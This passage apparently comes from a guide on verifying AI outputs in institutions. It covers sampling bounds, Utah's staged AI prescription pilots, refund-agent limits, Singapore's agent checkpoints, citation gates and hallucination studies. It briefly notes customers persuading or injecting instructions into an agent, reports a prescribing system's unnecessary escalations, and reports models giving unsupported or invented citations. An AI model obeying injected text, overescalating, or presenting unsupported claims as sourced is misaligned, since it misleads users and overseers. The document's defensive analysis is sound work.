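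Most samples will contain some errors, and the bound rises quickly with each one:

| Errors found in 300 outputs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

When the sample is a small part of the total, the bound depends on how many outputs the checker reads and hardly at all on how many the system produced. A rule such as "check 10%" therefore works poorly. The bank would have to read 2,000 meeting summaries a month, far more than it needs, but only 20 outputs from a system that produced 200. A sample of 20 can easily contain no errors even when the system is wrong 10% of the time.

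A bank may instead want a sample that alerts it to errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a checker needs to review 149 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) is 148.3. A checker who notices only half of the errors needs to review 299.

A single error is weak evidence of a problem if the bank already tolerates a 2% error rate. Suppose it wants to know whether a new model version has doubled the rate to 4%, and it investigates whenever a monthly sample of 149 contains six or more errors. It would investigate about one month in twelve by chance if the rate were still 2%, and only a little more than half the time if the rate had doubled. To detect a doubling more reliably, the bank could pool several months of samples if the system hadn't changed in between, or read a much larger sample in the first weeks after an update.

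### Rare, severe errors

Suppose one summary in 10,000 causes serious harm, for example by naming the wrong person as the subject of a misconduct allegation. The bank would produce about two such summaries a month. If it reviewed a random sample of 300 each month, each sample would have a 3% chance of including one, so the bank would find its first after almost three years on average. To have a 95% chance of finding one, it would have to review about 30,000 summaries, more than it produces in a month.

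Targeted sampling means checking more of the outputs where serious errors are likely. Suppose 200 of the month's summaries mention discipline, redundancies or legal advice, and one of the two serious errors is among them. A careful checker who read all 200 would find it. If the same checker read 200 random summaries instead, the chance of finding either error would be about 2%. FINRA's figures show a similar concentration, with first-year firms making most of the noncompliant filings submitted before first use.

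A targeted sample can't give the overall error rate, because the checker deliberately chose risky outputs. It also finds only the kinds of error somebody thought to look for. The bank therefore needs a random sample too. Reading 149 random summaries and the 200 sensitive ones would take about 29 hours a month, less than 2% of the time needed to review everything.

Even a perfect targeted check finds the error only after colleagues have read the summary. If the harm is done by then, as it may well be with a false allegation, the bank should stop using the summariser for those meetings or have a person review the summary before colleagues read it.

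### Utah's staged release of AI prescriptions

An institution can start by requiring approval for every output and relax the check as evidence comes in. Utah is doing this with medical prescriptions. Nolla Health has an app that scans an adult's face, asks about symptoms and medical history, and prescribes creams and gels for acne. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxed the state's rules for the company for 12 months. The agreement is not an endorsement, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

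ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the stages as the company describes them. The last column adds the 3/n bound:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' check | Minimum length | Upper bound on serious events if none occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | 4 weeks | 3% |
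| Review afterwards | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case, at least weekly | 8 weeks | 0.6% |
| Sampling | The rest | A physician reviews 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given | Depends on volume |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also gives a monthly sample of at least 10%, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports a weekly sample. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed "hard stops" and the state's written approval. Hard stops are rules that automatically block or escalate patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to physician review of every case.

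One hundred patients are enough to reveal frequent errors. If the app chose the wrong treatment for one patient in ten, the physicians would see about ten such cases. But a hundred patients are far too few to show that serious harm is rare. Even 500 patients without a serious event would be consistent with a rate of about one in 170. Most of the app's safety comes from restricting it to pre-approved topical treatments. The same counts would be much weaker evidence for a system that prescribed blood thinners.

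With only 100 cases, the 95% agreement target also can't reliably distinguish apps just above it from apps just below it. An app with a true agreement rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of reaching the target by luck, and one with a rate of 93% has a nearly 30% chance. An app whose true rate is exactly 95% would fail almost 40% of the time. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real-world cases, so by its own figures it would probably pass.

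Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set a harder test for Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The test requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. If Legion barely passed, the results would still support true agreement rates above about 96% and 98%, respectively.

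Rare errors become hard to find again in the sampling stage. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one was dangerous, a 10% sample would have a 10% chance of including it. Reviewing every reported side effect is a form of targeted sampling and should help a lot, but it depends on patients connecting the problem with the treatment and reporting it.

### Results so far

Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results by early December 2026. An older Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for up to 191 drugs, does have some results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on its first five months, when physicians still had to approve every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the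 physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

Before starting a trial, an institution should decide which of those two figures counts. Asking a second reviewer only about the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the first physician agreed with the system. Those cases may include the most dangerous errors, those that both the system and the physician missed. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

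About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is encouraging for the system and its physicians together, but it is much weaker evidence about the system alone, because a physician had to authorise every request. Cases where physicians disagreed with the system are better evidence of how it performs alone, and Doctronic's analyses rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk".

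The system was also cautious. It passed 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these escalations unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but it would change how the system handles borderline cases, and the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply to them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it. It also cites Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, who warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The simplest protection is to restart the case count after any change that could affect which cases the system approves.

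Doctronic was originally going to leave the approval stage after 250 renewals in total, an average of fewer than two per drug on its list. It could have passed by handling blood pressure pills well, even if it handled antidepressants badly. Utah has since corrected this weakness by requiring 250 renewals for each group of medications before that group can leave the approval stage.

The bank could release its refund agent in the same way. An employee would approve the first 300 refunds, colleagues would check the next 1,000 within a day of payment, and after that they would check only a sample. The agent handles about 100 refunds a day, so the approval stage would end after three days unless the bank also set a minimum period. That period should be at least a month, because customers may request different kinds of refunds at the end of a month than in the middle. The bank should also count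 overdraft fees and card fees separately, for the same reason that Utah separated its drugs.

### Limits on what an agent can do

An employee can ignore a bad summary, but by the time she reads about a bad refund, the money has moved. The bank has handed the agent the power to act, which the OCC calls transfer of agency, so it should decide how much damage the agent could do if its judgement failed completely. These limits would suit the refund agent:

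| Control | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permission list | The agent can read the fees on the account in question and refund one of them to that account | Payments to a stranger, or changes to an address |
| Cap per refund | The fee actually charged, up to $100 | A $90 refund of a $9 fee |
| Cap per account | $200 in three months | A third $100 refund to the same account within three months |
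| Cap per day | $6,000 across all accounts | A fault or fraud that spreads to thousands of accounts |
| Delay | 24 hours before payment | Errors that someone notices the same day |
| Employee's approval | Any refund to an account at another bank | Payments that the bank can't easily recover |

An ordinary program between the model and the payment system has to enforce these limits. Telling the model to "never refund more than $100" doesn't guarantee the limit, because a customer could persuade the model to ignore it or send text that the model mistakes for a new instruction. The permission list is stronger if the agent can submit only a fee's reference number and the program looks up the amount and destination.

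The daily cap does the most to limit the worst case. If the average refund is $30, the agent normally pays out about $3,000 a day. Without the cap, a fault that made it approve every request could cost the bank hundreds of thousands of dollars before anyone noticed in the monthly accounts. With the cap and a daily check of the log, the loss should stay close to $6,000. The cap will sometimes block valid refunds, such as on the day after the bank mistakenly charges 5,000 customers a fee. A manager would then learn of the mistake and could raise the cap for a day.

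Delayed execution makes an action reversible for a while. During the 24 hours, the bank can cancel a refund without having to take money back from the customer. The delay helps little if nobody looks at the queue, so an employee should check the largest and strangest refunds every day. A customer can wait a day for a $30 refund, but an agent that blocks stolen cards has to act at once. For that agent, the bank would do better to make the block easy to lift.

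### Approving only irreversible steps

The bank could instead have an employee approve every refund, but she would see more than 140 requests each working day. She would probably develop approval fatigue, like the users of Anthropic's coding agent, who approved more than nine in ten permission requests. In the test that Hyrax reported, people blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later on. If 1% of the bank's refunds were wrong and its employee did no better, she would stop between one and five of the 30 wrong refunds a month.

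A person reviewing refunds might do considerably better, because refunds are easier to judge than programming commands. But even reviewers who had just started missed five out of six dangerous commands, so tiredness can't fully explain the misses. People usually approve a request when they lack the facts to judge it, even when they aren't tired.

Requiring approval only for irreversible steps keeps the number of requests manageable. If 60 refunds a month go to accounts at other banks, the employee will see about three requests a day. Each request should show her the fee, the policy that allows the refund and the customer's earlier refunds, so that she can decide without opening four other systems.

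"Irreversible" is hard to define because an agent can take several steps that are easy to undo individually but not together. Changing a customer's address and ordering a replacement card are each reversible, but together they can put a working card in a thief's hands. The bank should therefore look at what an agent's permissions allow in combination. This is easy for the refund agent, which can do only one thing, and much harder for a general office assistant with access to email, files and payments.

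### Singapore's safeguards for agents

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it wrote with banks and technology firms. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework is for agents that can act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

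SAFR puts checkpoints between an agent's decision and its execution. Each checkpoint verifies that a proposed action stays within the agent's mandate and risk limits, and records it before it takes effect, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). A checkpoint can also call for human review. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* argues that institutions have to set the boundaries beforehand and enforce them in real time because agents increasingly work faster than people can practically intervene.

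The program that checks the bank's refunds is a small version of such a checkpoint. It works well because "up to $100" and "a fee on this account" are conditions that a program can test. A checkpoint for an agent that approves credit could confirm that the loan is under a limit and the file is complete, but it couldn't easily tell whether the agent had misread the applicant's payslip. SAFR-style checks are therefore better at limiting the harm from a bad decision than at detecting one, and the bank would still need sampling or human review to check the decisions themselves.

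Firms have tried SAFR in payments and treasury operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice, according to Xinhua. Those trials suggest that the checkpoints are practical to build but don't show that they prevent losses. The framework is also voluntary, as it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation (Baker McKenzie, 2026). MAS's separate AI guidelines, from October 2026, do hold institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank in Singapore that bought its refund agent from a supplier would still be accountable for the agent's refunds.

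In *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, Tan (2026) quotes Menon, who used to run MAS, asking why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager. That comparison is a good starting point for setting limits, but an agent may need tighter limits than a person. A branch employee who can refund $100 on her own authority might handle 20 requests a day, which limits how much a misunderstanding can cost. An agent with the same authority could repeat the misunderstanding thousands of times, so the refund agent needs a daily cap that the employee never needed.

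Customers now have agents too. In November 2026 Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, warned people not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts, because safeguards are still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't tell it apart from the customer, so it can do whatever the customer can and the bank can't apply a permission list to it. To address this, MAS is developing a common "know your agent" protocol that would help banks establish what a customer's agent may do and how far its access extends (CNA, 2026, *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts*).

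Until banks can tell programs from customers, a refund agent may be dealing with other programs without the bank's knowledge. Few people will spend half an hour arguing over a $9 fee, but a program acting for thousands of customers can ask for every fee back, every month, and reword each request until one succeeds. The bank should count repeated requests as well as payments, and send an account's third request about the same fee to an employee.

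## Requiring citations

Employees usually can't spot a wrong answer from the invented bank's policy assistant, and having a colleague review every answer would take about 833 hours a month. A citation gate avoids most of that work by requiring the assistant to cite the part of the policy manual that supports each answer. Someone still has to read the cited passage, and a quick look can miss errors in the citation.

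### Four questions about a citation

Suppose the assistant tells an employee that she may refund a customer's overdraft fee twice a year, and cites section 6.3 of the manual. A citation gate can ask four questions about this answer:

| Question | How the answer could fail | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The manual has no section 6.3 | A program that looks up the section |
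| Does it say what the answer claims? | Section 6.3 allows one refund a year | A program can confirm a quotation, but a reader has to judge whether it supports the claim |
| Is it authoritative and current? | Section 6.3 comes from a draft or from last year's manual | A program, if the bank records the status and dates of each version |
| Does the answer leave out contrary material? | Section 9.1 bars refunds on accounts under fraud review | A reader who knows the policy |

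*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) divides legal checks in much the same way. A free lookup tool can expose an invented case, but only a careful reader will notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. Checking whether a later court overturned the case requires a citator, a service that tracks what happened to each decision. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice a missing argument.

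Even the first check can go wrong if the database is incomplete. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave AI checkers excerpts from legal briefs, some with planted errors. The excerpts included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, couldn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, while OpenAI's GPT-5 looked elsewhere before deciding and flagged 25%. The bank's check is easier because it has the complete manual.

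Models can help with the second question but make many mistakes. In the same test, GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the planted errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (63%), but only 24% of its flags were false alarms. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error. Errors are rarer in ordinary work, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

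A narrower tool did better. *GANDR* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on 148 legal claims with those of two people with legal training. The model flagged 88% of the claims they questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. The people saw only the claims the tool had extracted from each answer, so the test didn't count any it missed. A checker like this could help an employee decide which citations to read first, but it misses too much to replace her.

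Citations also need to be precise. In the Princeton test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page. A bank would have a similar problem if it let its assistant cite a whole 40-page chapter, so it should require a paragraph number.

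On the third question, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that citing a real source isn't enough, because the source's authority also depends on its jurisdiction, date and status. A bank can record most of this in advance by marking each paragraph with the dates and branches it applies to.

The fourth question is the hardest because an omission leaves nothing in the answer to check. A program can test every citation in the answer and still miss a relevant exception in another chapter.

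### Retrieval with quoted passages

Many assistants first search a set of documents and then have the model write an answer from what the search found, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The bank could add quotations to it like this:

1. The bank divides the manual into numbered paragraphs and records when each took effect.
2. When an employee asks a question, a search program selects the ten current paragraphs that match it best.
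3. The model writes an answer from those paragraphs. For each claim, it gives a paragraph number and copies the exact words it relies on.
4. An ordinary program checks that the words appear in that paragraph, and withholds the answer if they don't.
5. The employee sees each claim with the quotation directly below it and a link to the full section.
6. If the search finds nothing relevant, the assistant says so and sends the question to the policy team.

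The fourth step reliably stops invented paragraphs and quotations, but a false claim can still appear above a genuine quotation. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) recounts how Van Dort and Heuss studied the internals of one such system and found that whether the model adds a citation is separate from where its statement came from. A model might therefore write something it learned in training and attach a paragraph on the same subject.

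Omissions often start at the second step. If the exception isn't among the ten paragraphs, the model probably won't mention it. The bank can reduce this risk by having the program also fetch every paragraph that the first ten refer to, which works as long as the manual includes the cross-references.

### How often sources support the text

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with links. The agents worked on 130 questions, and another model compared each claim with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

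The method may make the models look worse than they were. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, some of which may have needed no source. Still, the gap is large enough that a working link to a relevant page is poor evidence for a specific claim.

Longer searches made the problem worse. The researchers let two models use between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as web searches. As the number of calls rose, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained just as relevant. These results suggest that staff should check a long report with a hundred links more carefully than a short answer with two, though they may well trust the long report more.

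Other recent results vary widely. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on medical questions. An estimated 57% of cited statements were supported by their sources, and 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit of 98,020 claims that found only about 11% insufficiently supported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

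These figures depend heavily on the questions, how researchers split an answer into claims, and how strict the judge is. A bank can't use them to predict how well an assistant will cite its manual. That should be easier than searching the open web, but the bank would have to grade a sample of answers to find out.

A Stanford team tested commercial legal research tools, some of which their vendors marketed as free of hallucinations. The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or its source didn't support it. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in another study. The Stanford team deliberately included difficult queries, such as questions with a false premise, so the tools might make fewer errors in a lawyer's ordinary work.

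In medicine, Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, which uses a model to check whether each cited source supports its statement. In 2025, they reported that 50% to 90% of the answers from seven models lacked full support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The rate for answers is much higher because a single unsupported statement means the answer is not fully supported.

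In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers about the news from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%.

It is hard to say how much has changed since then. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that studies of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks, and test particular tools at one moment. Liu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison over time. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, meaning that the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference. The rate fell to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.6% for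 GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

Invented sources have therefore become much rarer, though not steadily. There is no similar evidence that real sources now support the claims more often. SourceCheckup's unsupported rate of 30% is within the range of the 2026 results, although models newer than those tested may do better. A gate that checks only whether a source exists will miss most of the remaining errors.

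### Whether readers open the sources

People rarely click on citations in ordinary use. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside it in 1% of visits. Many of those searches were probably trivial, so people may check more when an answer matters.

But people didn't check much more when a study asked them to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students evaluate answers from nine assistants. Even with the assistant whose references they used most, the students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked about 12%. Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, but they had a better reason to check than most office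 workers do.

People describe their checking habits as much better than they are. In a survey of 1,000 US users, 95% reported verifying chatbot answers at least some of the time (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). A bank should therefore use its logs to measure how often staff open sources, instead of asking them.

Citations can also make people trust an answer more without checking it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the links were random ones taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links raised trust further. The study counted holding the mouse over a link to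 see its address as checking it, and by that measure people checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people found much weaker effects. Source labels changed people's impressions only slightly, and their ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no label. Participants saw a screenshot with icons and couldn't open anything, which may explain part of the difference. It is therefore uncertain how much unearned trust citations create. But participants were poor at spotting errors with or without labels. On a five-point accuracy scale, they gave correct answers an average of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. One incorrect answer gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

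In interviews for the same study, eight people preferred excerpts from the source because these took less effort to check. That is a small number, but their preference fits the low click rates. A quotation below the claim doesn't require a click, though a busy employee can still skip it, and automation bias may lead her to accept a claim that the quotation doesn't support.

### What courts require of lawyers

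Courts are a good test of citation rules because opposing lawyers have a reason to check every source and judges can punish false citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented.

The leading UK ruling is *Ayinde* (June 2025), in which the High Court of England and Wales considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, 18 of the 45 cited authorities didn't exist, and others didn't contain the words quoted from them or didn't support the argument. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI.

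The court held that lawyers must check research done with AI against authoritative sources before relying on it, even if someone else did the research. It referred the lawyers involved to their regulators and listed possible sanctions, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings. It also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not been enough. A bank could likewise make the employee who passes on a policy answer responsible for its citation, even if a colleague put the question to the assistant.

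Some US states are writing the duty into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to Florida's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". According to *Commit or Abstain?*, Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings, and the State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. All three go beyond checking that a case exists, but none of these descriptions mentions contrary material. Older professional rules in many places require lawyers to disclose binding decisions that go against their client.

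Penalties for errors in AI-assisted legal briefs vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) recounts a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in a brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

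The cases in that brief were real, so a lookup tool would not have flagged them. Brinsa notes that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500 personally but did not fine the firm. Telling people to verify citations is evidently weak protection if nothing stops them from submitting unverified ones.

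The best-known count of such incidents is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In the UK, a separate tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

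The total keeps growing, but the quarterly numbers have started to fall:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, although Charlotin may still find more decisions. He mainly credits better models and tools, and considers the problem small relative to the total number of court cases. Liu and colleagues were more pessimistic in June, arguing that the problem wouldn't correct itself, but the newest ChatGPT model in their trend was from late 2025.

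The decline is encouraging, but it mostly concerns the easiest errors to prove. A judge can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist, while showing that a real case doesn't support an argument takes longer, and many such errors probably never reach the database. The obvious kind also still gets past experienced lawyers. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a post by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

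### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

Outside court, often nobody has a strong reason to check citations. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to Australia's employment department. The report, a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that its team had used a language model, and the department said the findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

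Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the false references after the department published the report. He observed that the corrected version replaced some of them with several real references each, which suggested to him that the original claims hadn't come from any particular source. Someone who writes a claim first can nearly always find a real publication on the same subject, and it will pass a check that it exists. A client should therefore ask for the supporting passage as well as the title.

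Checking that references exist takes little effort, yet many institutions still don't do it well. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals' publication checks caught only a fraction of them. In June 2026, a KPMG report about AI turned out to contain AI hallucinations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI*).

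### A rule for the bank's policy answers

The bank's rule could read:

The assistant may answer only from paragraphs of the policy manual in force that day. For every statement about a fee, limit, deadline or entitlement, it must show a paragraph number and the exact words that support the statement, along with any exceptions to which the cited paragraph refers. A program must confirm the paragraph and the words before the employee sees the answer. If either check fails, the question goes to the policy team. The employee must read the quoted words before she repeats the answer to a customer. If they don't support the answer, she must report it and not use it. Anyone who copies an answer must copy its citations too.

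If reading the quotations in an answer takes 20 seconds, reading them in all 10,000 answers would take about 56 hours a month instead of 833. Suppose that 200 answers are wrong. In 60 of them the quotation is missing or out of date, in 100 the answer misdescribes a real paragraph, and in 40 it leaves out an exception. (These numbers are also invented.) The program would stop the first 60. If employees read the quotations half of the time and always noticed a mismatch, they would catch 50 of the 100 misdescriptions, leaving 90 wrong answers. If they had to click on a link to see the source and did so 10% of the time, they would catch only ten, leaving 130.

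Suppose an employee asks how long a customer has to dispute a card payment and pastes in an old email about the subject. The assistant answers "90 days" and quotes the email's wording as paragraph 12.4. The current paragraph 12.4 gives customers 60 days, so the program can't find the quoted words there and, under the rule, withholds the answer.

The rule would miss a different kind of error. Another employee asks whether she can refund the fee for a replacement card. The assistant says she can do so once a year and correctly quotes paragraph 8.2. But an appendix excludes student accounts, and paragraph 8.2 doesn't refer to it. The program passes the answer because the source is real and current and supports it. The employee reads the quotation and promises a student a refund that the bank's policy doesn't allow.

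To find such gaps, the policy team could regularly ask the assistant questions whose exceptions the team already knows, and include some ordinary answers in its sample checks. When the team finds a missing exception, it should add a cross-reference to the manual, which would also help employees who look up the policy themselves.

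## Independent review by people and by other models

The invented bank requires independent review for 4,000 complaint replies and 500 letters explaining loan refusals. These reviews take about 417 hours a month, and their value depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect. The earlier examples assumed a catch rate of one half. Doctors did worse than that in some experiments with AI output, though reviewers did much better on some other tasks.

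### What makes a review independent

A reviewer who didn't produce the output can still add very little. If a colleague reads a loan refusal letter without opening the applicant's file, she can catch a spelling mistake or a rude sentence, but she can't tell whether the reasons are true. She needs the decision record, time to read it, and enough knowledge of lending to understand it. She also needs the authority to reject the letter without first persuading the team that wants to send it. Bank supervisors expect much the same of people who challenge models, as data protection authorities do of people who review automated decisions.

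Ideally, the reviewer also decides what the output should say before she reads it. In the earlier example of a letter that adds "limited credit history" to the real reasons for a refusal, a reviewer who starts with the letter may see nothing odd. If she has already written down the real reasons from the record, she will notice the invented one and any real one the letter leaves out.

Two reviewers can work separately and still make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty source. For example, if a language model misreads an applicant's payslip and the wrong income goes into the decision record, every reviewer who checks the decision letter only against that record will miss the error.

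### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have had nurses double-check medicines for decades. In an independent check, each nurse works out the right drug and dose from the patient's chart without telling the other what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for instance by holding up a syringe and asking, "Two milligrams of morphine, all right?"

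In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of those doses, hospital policy required an independent double-check, and the policy explained the steps in detail with a flow chart. This is what the nurses did:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

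The observers counted 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. The rates are high because they counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to tell whether independent checking works. But a manager who looked only at whether a second nurse had taken part would have concluded that nearly everyone was following the policy.

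For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check. They double-checked 416, which had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 in the rest. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have doubts of their own, although the doses the nurses chose to check may also have differed from the rest.

The wider research doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces errors. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses complied. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones. In a randomized simulation, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who had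 to double-check found the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who didn't have to. That suggests a benefit, but two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient safety organisation, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies are lacking but still recommends independent double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. This seems right, since a check that nurses rarely perform as intended hasn't been tested fairly. The institute's advice also suggests that a bank should require independent review for only a few kinds of output and make sure it happens.

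Nurses have understandable reasons for not double-checking properly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low all reduced compliance. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Most of these conditions also exist in an office with a queue of complaint replies to check.

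### How well doctors catch a model's errors

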